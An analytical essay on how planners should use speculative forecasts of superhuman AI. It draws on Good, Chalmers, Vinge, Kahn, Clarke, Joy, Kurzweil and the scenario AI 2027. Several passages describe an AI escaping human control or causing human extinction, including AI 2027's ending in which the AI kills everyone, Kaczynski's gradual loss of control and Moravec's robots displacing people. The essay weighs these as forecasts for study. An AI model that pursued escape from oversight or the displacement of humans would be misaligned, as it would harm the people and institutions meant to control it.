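# Should speculative forecasts of superhuman AI widen or constrain planning?

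## What the dispute is about

Speculative forecasts of superhuman AI are claims that machines will one day far outdo people at intellectual work, and that this will change economies, governments and perhaps the human species beyond recognition. They are speculative because there is no settled theory of such developments and no close precedent from which to estimate how often or how fast they happen. Statisticians, roboticists and novelists have published such forecasts since the 1960s, often presenting the change as something to hope for.

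The dispute is about what planners should do with speculative forecasts of superhuman AI. A ministry or company that takes the forecasts seriously may prepare for events its staff would otherwise never have considered. It may also commit money or support laws for a future that never arrives, or neglect problems it already has. People who agree about the technology can disagree about how to plan for it, partly because they fail to distinguish different kinds of statement.

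### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or about how likely it is. A scenario is a worked-out account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability attached. A recommendation is a claim about what somebody should do. Here is one of each about the same event, a company handing its AI research over to AI:

- Forecast: there is a 30 percent chance that a leading company will do this by the end of 2030.
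- Scenario: in 2029 a company does this, pulls two years ahead of its rivals within months, and the government learns of it from a newspaper.
- Recommendation: governments should make companies give notice before they do this.

Planners can eventually check the forecast against what happens, although one outcome is weak evidence about whether 30 percent was the right number. The scenario can be useful even if nothing like it ever happens, as long as its events are consistent with one another and planners learn something from it. The recommendation depends on burdens and values as well as on odds. Someone who puts the chance at 3 percent might still want the notice rule, because giving notice requires little effort.

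Readers often mistake scenarios for forecasts. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small equity research firm, published an account of an economic collapse in 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and measured national output rises while the economy people live in declines. Citrini called this a "thought experiment" and not a forecast, according to The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026). Less than three weeks later the economist Raghuram Rajan (2026), in *Time to think about AI job losses, possible responds*, wrote that the scenario had caused panic in financial markets, and in the next sentence called it "this forecast". Share prices alone can't show whether investors made the same mistake or sensibly priced in a possibility they had been ignoring.

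Public bodies try to prevent the confusion with labels. The *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (Josephs and Miles, 2026) labels the 50-year scenarios of Britain's budget watchdog "not forecasts". The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of 2030, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a sharp acceleration, without estimating how likely any of them is.

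### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred

Planners also sort futures by how seriously they take them. The foresight scholar Joseph Voros describes the usual categories in *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017). A possible future is one that might happen, perhaps through knowledge nobody has yet (his example is warp drive). A plausible future could happen given what people now understand about physics and society. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because current trends point to it. Every probable future is therefore also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Preferred futures are the ones somebody thinks should happen, whether that person considers them likely or absurd.

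Voros stresses that all of these are judgements made in the present, and that they change. The Moon landing began in his "preposterous" category, moved inward through most of the others, and is now history.

Probability is the hardest of these to judge for superhuman AI. Most forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the whole system works, as the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) explains, and they become less reliable over long periods because the system changes. Superhuman AI would be such a change, so the usual method for judging a future "probable" is weakest here, and forecasters have to rely on argument instead.

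Aspirational forecasts cause a different problem because they present the future they describe as a goal worth reaching. Readers may then struggle to tell how much of the forecast rests on evidence and how much on a wish. A prescriptive scenario, which shows what its writers think should happen rather than what they expect, is less likely to mislead them if it is labelled as prescriptive. The Government Office for Science recommends one such exercise, backcasting, in which officials choose the 2030 they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

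### Good's argument and its descendants

The argument behind most forecasts of superhuman AI comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
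3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. People who quote him tend to leave out his closing condition. The quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* stops just before it, and so does the one the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses to introduce the idea in *The Singularity*, although Chalmers later lists the end of the human race among the dangers.

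Chalmers also tightened the logic by setting the argument out as three premises, so that a sceptic has to say which one is false. The premises are that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon lead to AI beyond the cleverest human, and that this will soon lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. "Soon" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention.

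The idea reached a wide public in the years between Good and Chalmers. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match human intelligence by 2010, and looked forward to machines as humanity's "mind children". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His "singularity" is the point at which such intelligence drives progress and existing models of the world stop working. He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and counted human extinction among the possible results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous in 2005 with a more hopeful book that put the singularity at 2045.

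Later writers have mostly replaced Good's vocabulary with three other terms. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, a much lower standard than Chalmers's mouse comparison sets. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, so that each improvement helps produce the next. A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before, usually through recursive self-improvement.

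In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) describes a wide range of estimates for the speed of a takeoff. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years. In a model by Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, the same rise takes less than eighteen months. Bostrom uses "fast takeoff" only for one that is over in minutes, hours or days.

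Good's steps don't specify how much each improvement helps with the next, so they leave the speed open. Suppose each improvement makes *r* further improvements of the same size possible, on average. If *r* stays above one, the process keeps growing. If *r* is 0.8, the process stops after a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or five times the first improvement.

Thorstad gives two reasons to expect *r* to fall. The first is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on chips dropped eighteenfold, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule only because the industry kept adding labour and capital. The second is that bottlenecks limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the algorithm gets at most ten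 times faster. Both points are strong evidence against growth over many orders of magnitude, but weaker evidence against a modest increase. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" past current knowledge, which may be all that superintelligence in the lower sense requires.

Some of what these writers foresaw is no longer speculative in late 2026. AI systems pass professional exams in law and medicine, work for long stretches with little supervision and beat experts in certain fields. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2024, leading models could finish software tasks of roughly 4 minutes on their own about half the time. By February 2026 the figure was 12 hours, with early signs of tasks lasting weeks. A forecast that machines will do a skilled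 programmer's day of work unaided has therefore come true. Superintelligence across virtually every task, AI research with no people involved and a takeoff that nobody can steer are still speculative. Some people dispute this for takeoff. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way, though he described a steep curve with no single tipping point, which is a looser idea than Good's intelligence explosion.

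### Widening and constraining

A forecast can widen planning by adding to the futures people test a plan against. It can also constrain planning, if people commit money, law or strategy to one expected future and so rule out some options.

Suppose a finance ministry reads a forecast of mass unemployment from AI. It could widen its planning by adding the case to its stress tests, which run a budget through bad conditions to see what breaks. Officials would work out how far income-tax receipts would fall and which programmes would run short of cash, and then they might change very little. Or the ministry could constrain its planning by treating mass unemployment as the future it expects and replacing taxes on wages with taxes on computing power. If the jobs survived, it would have given up a large and dependable source of revenue for nothing, and changing back would take years.

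The first half of the example closely resembles a plan at the Bank of England. Bloomberg reported in *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock Amid Job Loss Fears* (2026) that the Bank was planning to war-game a full-blown AI shock and would consider adding the results to its bank stress tests to capture a possible surge in loan defaults.

In practice, widening planning and constraining it can be hard to distinguish. When Britain's health department adapted the five official AI scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. The department did not commit money or make law, so it constrained nothing in the strict sense. But the exercise won't test how health policies would fare if AI progress slowed.

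Constraining is sometimes the right choice, since some measures work only if a government commits to them before the evidence is in. It is risky with speculative forecasts because a single forecast can justify opposite commitments, and a planner who commits to one loses much of the freedom to change to the other. A government that expects superintelligence within five years, and thinks the first country to have it will dominate the others, will race to build it and treat every precaution as lost time. A government that expects the same machine to escape control will try to halt the research, and will forgo whatever cures and wealth it might have brought. Vinge argued that a halt was hopeless because the competitive advantage of automation is so great that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Chalmers leaves the option open, since he includes active prevention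 among his defeaters.

### Three positions

Defenders of radical forecasts say that such forecasts widen planning by making people consider futures they would otherwise miss. Chalmers argues that even a small chance of a singularity would make it worth thinking about what forms it might take. Some critics reply that the hopeful forecasts play down the danger of change that nobody controls. Others say that all speculation, hopeful or fearful, draws planning away from what people can know. Thorstad traces this complaint to a panel of AI researchers who regretted their field's tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes".

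The two groups of critics hold conflicting positions, because a warning about uncontrolled change is itself a speculative forecast, often built on the steps of Good's argument. Anyone who wants planners to set speculation aside has to set that warning aside as well.

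## The case that radical forecasts widen what planners consider

People who defend speculative forecasts don't usually ask planners to believe them. They care about which futures a plan has to survive, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Planners extrapolate from experience. They ask what has happened before, and how often.
2. Some large changes have no precedent, so planners who work this way will leave them out.
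3. A concrete speculative forecast puts such a change on the list.
4. Planners can often prepare for a listed change at low cost, which is worth doing even if the change is unlikely.

The claim about low cost rests on a calculation. Suppose a £1 million preparation would cut a £10 billion loss by 5 percent, saving £500 million if the disaster comes. Its expected savings exceed its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500. Nobody can measure so small a chance for an unprecedented event, but a planner only has to judge whether it exceeds 0.2 percent.

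### Failures of nerve and of imagination

The best-known argument against relying on experience comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which the blog post *Quotes* (2025) excerpts at length. Clarke collected examples of eminent scientists wrongly declaring something impossible. He blamed some on a "failure of nerve", in which the expert has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. He blamed others on a "failure of imagination", in which the expert reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

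Clarke's gravest example of a failure of nerve is Vannevar Bush, who ran the American scientific effort in the Second World War. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that nobody knew how to build a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city, and that he was confident nobody would for a very long time. "I think we can leave that out of our thinking," he said. Clarke answers that the size of such a rocket was already easy to calculate. The bomb weighed five tons, so a rocket to carry it between continents had to weigh about 200 tons, against 14 for the German V-2. The Pentagon virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years. The Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket and used it to reach space first.

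The story supports the defenders, but less simply than Clarke would like. He admits that by the time the Soviet rocket was ready, hydrogen bombs had become so much lighter that the military no longer needed a rocket that large. Holding back the money was therefore defensible. Sputnik went up twelve years after Bush spoke, so "many years" wasn't a bad guess either. Bush's mistake was telling people to stop thinking about such rockets, because a few engineers could have kept studying them without building anything.

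Clarke's example of failed imagination is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to uncover the structure of the atom but made fun of people who predicted that someone would one day harness the energy inside it. The first chain reaction started in Chicago in 1942, five years after he died. According to Clarke, Rutherford had not considered that somebody might discover a nuclear reaction that released more energy than it took to start. More nerve would not have helped him, because everything he knew supported his view. For such cases, Clarke recommends imagining oneself back in 1900 and asking how much of today's technology the best scientists of that year would have found incomprehensible.

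The futurist James Dator turned the lesson into a rule in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, writing that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous. He reasons that new technologies allow new behaviour, while people's sense of what is normal comes from the old ones. An accurate description of life after a large technical change will therefore sound stupid or obscene to people living before it, and one that sounds sensible has probably left the change out. But Dator accepts that some of futurists' ideas deserve ridicule, and he expects futurists to gather evidence until a ridiculous idea looks plausible enough to act on. Voros drew on both men's rules for his category of "preposterous" futures, as The Voroscope's *On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015) explains.

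### Thinking through a nuclear war

In 1960 Herman Kahn, the strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, published a book on how to avoid a thermonuclear war and how to cope with one. Many critics objected that nobody should have written it. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962) compared them to ancient kings who punished messengers for bad news. The punishment didn't change the news, and it left some kings too poorly informed to avoid serious errors. Kahn wanted planners to ask how likely an accidental war was, what conditions would be like after an attack on fifty American cities, and whether the survivors would envy the dead.

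Kahn made an exception for dangers that thinking cannot reduce. Everyone will die, for example, and he thought it good that few people dwell on it. In his view, reluctance to think about a danger goes too far only when it brings the danger nearer. Planners can therefore test a speculative forecast by asking whether they would do anything differently after thinking it through. Kahn also warned against treating the worst as inevitable, because people who do so neglect preparations that seem useless or start to favour striking first.

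Kahn's later influence is a less comfortable precedent. He maintained that the superpowers could fight a controlled nuclear war that spared cities, and that the United States should adopt a strategy to keep any war within those limits. Shuttleworth complained in *Closed System* that this view became orthodoxy among Western strategists although Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions. Kahn also drew up a "ladder" of escalation with 44 rungs. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, criticizes Cold War writing of this kind for relying on leaders to choose rationally after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Strategists had thus come to assume a possibility that Kahn had wanted people to examine, and his work began to constrain planning after first widening it.

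Defence planners still work in the way he recommended. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want governments to plan the same way for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Military staffs prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and give special attention to those nobody has prepared for. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for inconvenient cases often produces tools that also help in easier ones, though they offer this as a lesson from experience and don't measure it. If they are right, the defenders' case is considerably stronger, because much of the money isn't wasted when the forecast turns out to be false.

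### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the fullest version of this argument as it applies to superhuman AI. They think AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten, because they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 percent a year worldwide.

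A made-up example shows how badly experience could mislead a planner. Suppose human research effort grows by 4 percent a year, AI research effort grows twentyfold each year, and AI effort today equals 1 percent of human effort. Total effort grew by about 5 percent over the past year, which looks normal. It would grow by 23 percent over the next year and quadruple the year after. More effort doesn't guarantee proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a smaller speed-up in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

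To show what a century of change in a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes of that to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the administration would have taken a much riskier course if it had faced a 24-hour deadline. Because people and parliaments don't speed up along with technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the decade to a century of change at the normal pace in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

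MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't leave all these problems to a superintelligence, because some will arrive before a trustworthy one exists, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. They list six kinds of preparation that could start now. Several are cheap, including early work on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space, and testing AI tools that help groups make decisions. But they also want to distribute data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would cost enormous sums. The argument that preparation is cheap doesn't cover that measure, so anyone proposing it has to show that the forecast is fairly likely or that the measure is worth having anyway.

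### AI 2027

A forecast doesn't have to be detailed to widen what planners consider. Clarke opened his book by declaring that all detailed attempts to predict the future look ludicrous within a few years, so he tried to mark out only the limits of what could happen. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, instead describes events almost month by month.

*AI 2027* was the first major release from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging, according to the group's *About Us* page. Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and he had become well known for the accuracy of a forecast he published in 2021 of AI up to 2026.

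The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped everything and did it again, according to their account reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Article*. After finishing that ending, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. In the current form of the exercise, 8 to 14 players take roles and spend four hours acting out events from April 2027 onwards. In most runs somebody builds superintelligence, and a few have escalated to a world war.

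The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the successor, Agent-2. These events are in the first half of the text, which a reader called Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a sceptical review, summarises the rest. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply. By September AI does all of the company's research, and progress is 50 times faster than before. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and political leaders has to decide whether to slow down.

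In one ending, the committee keeps racing to stay ahead of China, and the AI kills everyone. In the other, it slows the research and puts more effort into alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Most people then live on a basic income and do little work, while power becomes concentrated among those who control the AI.

Kokotajlo and his co-writers presented these dates as uncertain. In their story, AI goes during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at every task. They called that pace roughly their median guess, but thought it plausible that the change would go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

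In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) argued that when analysts stay abstract, no particular set of details seems worth working through, so they work through none. He thought that working through even a few arbitrarily chosen cases could teach them a lot.

Alexander's experience fits that. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he listed what he had changed his mind about while working on the scenario. One topic was open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, and which some people hope will stop a single company from becoming too powerful. In 2025 the open models were a year or two behind the leading ones, and the scenario's takeoff lasts only a year or two. So when the leading AIs pass human level, the open ones are only somewhat better than the best models of 2025, and too weak to check anyone's power. Alexander also concluded that at this speed there would be no time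 for a public campaign or a safety law, so a handful of company insiders would decide how careful to be. Both conclusions assume a fast takeoff and aren't evidence that one will happen, but he noticed them only after putting all the events on one timeline.

### Scenario scrutiny

The same team later proposed using stories to test policies. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the method, called scenario scrutiny, as trying to write a plausible scenario in which a given proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks "what happens next?" and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning each government and company has already made the moves that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. If someone in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why or change the story.

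Their main example comes from their own work on a prescriptive scenario for the American government, which they have since published as *AI 2040: Plan A* and which Lawfare describes as a pathway to delaying superintelligence. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The proposal is that the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder.
2. Both countries were racing until they signed, so each has a motive to carry on in secret while the other stops.
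3. Each therefore needs a way to check on the other, and much of the technology for doing so doesn't exist.
4. The writers went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification".
5. A programme that has to come well before the pause is something to push for now, so the writers changed their present policy priorities.

I find no dependence on exact dates in that conclusion.

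Anyone who wants an arms-control deal on AI, whether in 2027 or 2045, will need a way to verify it, and research on verification costs far less than a pause.

The team's treatment of retraining is more fragile because it assumes fully general AI. Displaced workers moved into new jobs in earlier waves of automation, so governments might plan to retrain people again. In the team's scenario, AI can do all knowledge work, so office workers move into manual jobs, then lose those too once automated researchers solve robotics. Retraining might work well if AI developed more slowly, and a ministry that dropped its retraining budget because of the exercise would be constraining its plans to a single forecast.

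The AI Futures Project treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, since a good storyteller can make almost any proposal succeed on paper. A commenter on the post objected that real leaders often act on ego or whim, which is close to the complaint about Kahn's ladder. The team answered that a scenario may include leaders who act against their own interests if the writer explains why.

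### What Clarke left out

Clarke chose cases in which the sceptics were wrong, so his chapters can't show how often sceptics are wrong. If experts had dismissed 25 ideas and 20 had come true, planners would be wise to count an expert's dismissal in an idea's favour. If experts had dismissed 2,000 ideas and the same 20 had come true, planners would do better to trust the experts nearly every time.

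Clarke claimed that almost all reliable prophets will be readers or writers of science fiction, but that no more than one percent of science-fiction readers will be reliable prophets. Even the first claim is doubtful. According to the critic Westfahl (2009), reading or writing science fiction gives no one a special ability to foresee the future. Dator's rule has the same limit as Clarke's claim, because even if useful ideas do sound ridiculous, an idea can sound ridiculous without being useful.

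Clarke also drew up two lists that weaken the defenders' case more than he seems to have noticed. One contains things people had imagined for centuries, including flying machines and submarines but also levitation, telepathy and communication with the dead. The other contains discoveries that, as far as he knew, nobody foresaw very far in advance, such as X-rays and transistors. If nobody forecast the biggest surprises, collecting more forecasts would not have alerted planners to them.

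Nuclear energy is also on the list of surprises, even though some people must have predicted it, since Rutherford mocked them for doing so. The likely explanation, from a passage reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), is that people who believed in atomic energy before 1940 almost certainly pictured complicated electrical machinery, and nobody imagined that bringing two lumps of metal together would be enough. They correctly predicted the outcome but were wrong about the mechanism. A government that took them seriously in 1935 could not have designed a bomb, but it might have paid attention sooner when physicists discovered fission.

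Being right about how a technology would work isn't always enough to plan on it. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of automatic computing in the early nineteenth century, and the British government gave him £17,000 towards a machine. He never finished it because nobody could yet make cogs and gears precisely enough. Clarke thinks the government more than recovered its money through the machine-tool industry Babbage helped create, but anyone who had planned on having the computer would have waited about a century.

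Defenders can reply that they need only a few dismissed ideas to come true and matter enormously, as nuclear weapons did. That answers the complaint about Clarke's selection, but it makes it important how many ideas are on the list. In the earlier calculation, a £1 million preparation saved £500 million if the disaster came. A government that prepares for 500 such disasters, only one of which happens, spends everything it saves. Planners therefore need some way to reject ideas, and Dator's demand for evidence is more useful for that than his rule about ridicule.

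### The price of detail

A detailed story also becomes less likely with each uncertain step it adds. In one such story, a company automates its AI research by 2028, it pulls far ahead of its rivals within a year, and the government then takes control of it. If each step has a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. With ten such steps, it falls below 3 percent.

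Readers tend to find a story more likely as it gains detail, because each detail makes it easier to picture. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this effect in a footnote that cites the "simulation heuristic", psychologists' name for people's habit of rating easily imagined events as more likely. A single plotline also can't convey how unsure its writers are. Inference Magazine points out that Lifland's 80 percent range for how long AI would take to gain one of the necessary skills ran from two weeks to 18 months. The magazine's reviewer thought the whole scenario read more like a "backwards rationalisation" of a singularity than a sound middle estimate.

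Kahn argued that a scenario isn't a prediction, so a low probability is no objection to it. This argument works for a stress test but less well for *AI 2027*, which presents its writers' best guess.

A better reply is that a forecast of little change also depends on a long sequence of events, though planners who expect this seldom write the sequence down. If the chance of getting through any one year without a drastic change in AI is 90 percent, the chance of getting through ten in a row is 35 percent, about the same as for the three-step story.

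Kahn also argued that mistakes in the details can be of secondary importance. An outcome can be fairly likely even when every route to it is unlikely. If there are twenty separate routes, each with a 2 percent chance, the outcome has a 40 percent chance. This is a reason to make preparations that would help on many of the routes, such as verification research, but not ones that would help only if spies steal a particular model in a particular month.

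A detailed forecast also lets critics identify exactly where they disagree, which is harder with a general claim that AI will soon transform the world. The Inference Magazine reviewer accepts that companies are on track to build a superhuman coder, but doubts the scenario's claim that it would make AI research five times faster. He estimates that research would be between 20 percent faster and three times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

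Scenarios are meant to counter tunnel vision and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whichever assumption came first, but *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, describes the evidence that they do so as mixed. A vivid scenario may itself become the new anchor. The AI Futures Project calls this perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, and recommends writing several from different starting points and favouring policies that would work in many of them. It has also offered $2,500 for high-quality alternatives to its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that the team hoped to inspire many other people to write scenarios. A ministry that reads only *AI 2027* misses the benefit of comparing several scenarios, and may just replace the future it used to expect with the one described there.

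## The case that hopeful forecasts play down uncontrolled change

A planner who takes superhuman AI seriously can still prepare for too little by considering only scenarios that turn out well. Critics have made this complaint about hopeful forecasts since at least 2000. They accept that machines may one day far surpass people, but object that the writers who look forward to this treat control of the machines as a minor problem that someone will solve along the way.

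People could lose control in several ways. An AI might resist its makers. Dangerous tools might spread to so many people that no government could police them. Or everybody might come to rely on machines whose decisions nobody can follow. A writer can discuss one of these at length and ignore the others, so page counts are a limited measure of how well the writer covers the risk. It matters more why the writer expects people to stay in control, and whether that reason would still hold if something went unexpectedly wrong.

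### Moravec's descendants

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec expected robots to match the complexity of people within a century and then go far beyond them. He begins with a future in which humanity's artificial offspring have displaced it, and he hopes people will be proud of them. For anyone who would rather not be left behind, he imagines a robot surgeon that copies a patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer, while the patient stays awake. He also gives a chapter to viruses and other programs that copy themselves without permission, though he doesn't treat them as a reason to stop.

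Moravec was blunter in a later book, *Robot*. Bill Joy (2000) quotes a passage from it in *Why the future doesn't need us* that compares people to South America's marsupials. The marsupials did well until a land bridge rose to North America, and slightly more efficient mammals from the north wiped out nearly all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by bidding against one another for matter, energy and space until no human could afford to live. He thought governments could hold this off, "perhaps for a long while", by taxing the robots' output.

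Moravec expected machines to replace people, so he didn't underrate the chance that people lose control. He didn't count it as a failure. A ministry can use his books as a warning, but to share his optimism, it would also have to accept that impressive successors make up for our disappearance. Most of the people a ministry serves would probably not accept that.

### Joy's argument for giving technologies up

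Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and felt sure that Kurzweil "had to be understating the dangers".

He was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had reprinted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people might lose control without any machine seizing it. People would leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines would make better ones. Eventually the decisions that keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

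Joy took his worries about the future Kurzweil predicted to Danny Hillis, who had built a powerful supercomputer. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This doesn't work as a reply to Kaczynski, who also described a gradual process, one that happens because people get used to each stage.

Joy's own argument goes further than Kaczynski's, and covers genetic engineering and nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) as well as robots:

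1. All three technologies could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb blows up once, but one replicator can become many, so a small accident can grow into a large one.
2. Building them would mostly take knowledge. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, which kept them in the hands of states. Individuals and small groups could make the new weapons.
3. Nothing in the work itself tells anyone when to stop. Companies do it for profit, each step looks sensible, and the last step before disaster might be a small one.
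4. Defence and escape would both fail. An artificial immune system against rogue nanomachines, for example, might attack the living world it was meant to protect.
5. People should therefore practise "relinquishment", which means not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

The first step relies on exponential growth, which can be frighteningly fast. If a replicator and each of its copies copied themselves once an hour, there would be about a trillion of them after 40 hours. But they would need enough raw material for a trillion copies. Limited raw material is one reason bacteria haven't covered the planet, even though some divide more than once an hour.

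Joy drew on the Manhattan Project for the third step. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, yet the physicists carried on after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought momentum was the most likely reason. The project did continue after its original purpose was gone, but it was a secret wartime military programme, and Joy was writing about commercial research.

His evidence for the final step is the weakest. Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was America's decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty banning them. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades. Joy recognised that his proposal would be harder to enforce than an arms treaty, because the new technologies don't divide neatly into military and commercial uses. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online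 and in laboratories, and he wanted scientists to take an oath and have the courage to blow the whistle.

His warning was also a speculative forecast. Physicists had once persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, but he changed his mind in 1999, when a colleague told him that molecular electronics had become practical. He then predicted that the breakthrough to self-copying "assemblers" was quite likely within twenty years. Nobody had built one by 2020. A government that had acted on his essay in 2000 would have restricted research for two decades to prevent a machine that nobody built in that time, and it might have lost a good deal of medical progress, depending on how broad the restrictions were.

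### Kurzweil's reply

Later that year, Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable, and he called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He thought a broad ban was hopeless because nanotechnology comes from many small advances across many fields, each with its own commercial reasons, rather than from a single project that a government can cancel. Stopping them all, he argued, would take something close to a totalitarian state, and even then the work would continue underground, leaving the expertise with the least responsible people and not with those trying to defend against them. He was willing to give up narrow lines of work, such as nanomachines able to copy themselves in the natural environment.

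Kurzweil offered computer viruses as evidence. They copy themselves and nobody has eliminated them, yet defenders have kept the harm tolerable without banning software. Joy had already pointed out that a computer virus does little worse than disable machines, whereas a physical replicator could damage the world outside computers. Kurzweil thought this difference helped his case, because people release viruses casually when no one will die, and defenders would work much harder if lives were at risk.

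That is a decent argument about engineered germs, where defenders can hope to be at least as clever as the attacker, but it gives little comfort about superintelligence. Kurzweil more or less conceded this in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), accepting that there can be no absolute protection against AI at or above the human level. He was still hopeful because he expected such AI to emerge through many small products that buyers could accept or reject, and expected people to merge with it, so that it would reflect human values "because it will be us".

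The book promises radically longer lives and a vast expansion of human intelligence. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, it predicts that AI will reach the human level around 2029 and that people and computers will essentially merge around 2045. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Each book has a whole chapter on the dangers, and the second book's chapter deals directly with AI that pursues the wrong goals. It describes technical remedies, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, and ends with cautious optimism.

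Kurzweil acknowledges that humans could lose control of AI, but he underweights the risk because he relies so heavily on humans merging with AI to prevent it. By his own dates, human-level AI arrives about sixteen years before the merger is complete. For much of that time the AI would not be "us", and he doesn't explain convincingly why a market of small products would keep it under control. Joy also reports that he gives humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for an unacceptably high risk of failure.

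### Brown and Duguid's objection to both men

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid replied to Joy in 2000 with an essay on "doom-and-gloom technofuturists". They thought Joy and Kurzweil had both made the mistake of projecting a technology forward on its own, leaving out the governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements that change it as it spreads. Their best example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until public opposition, especially in Europe, forced the companies behind it to retreat. Joy had mentioned the public's unease about such food, but it didn't affect his conclusion that nobody was in control.

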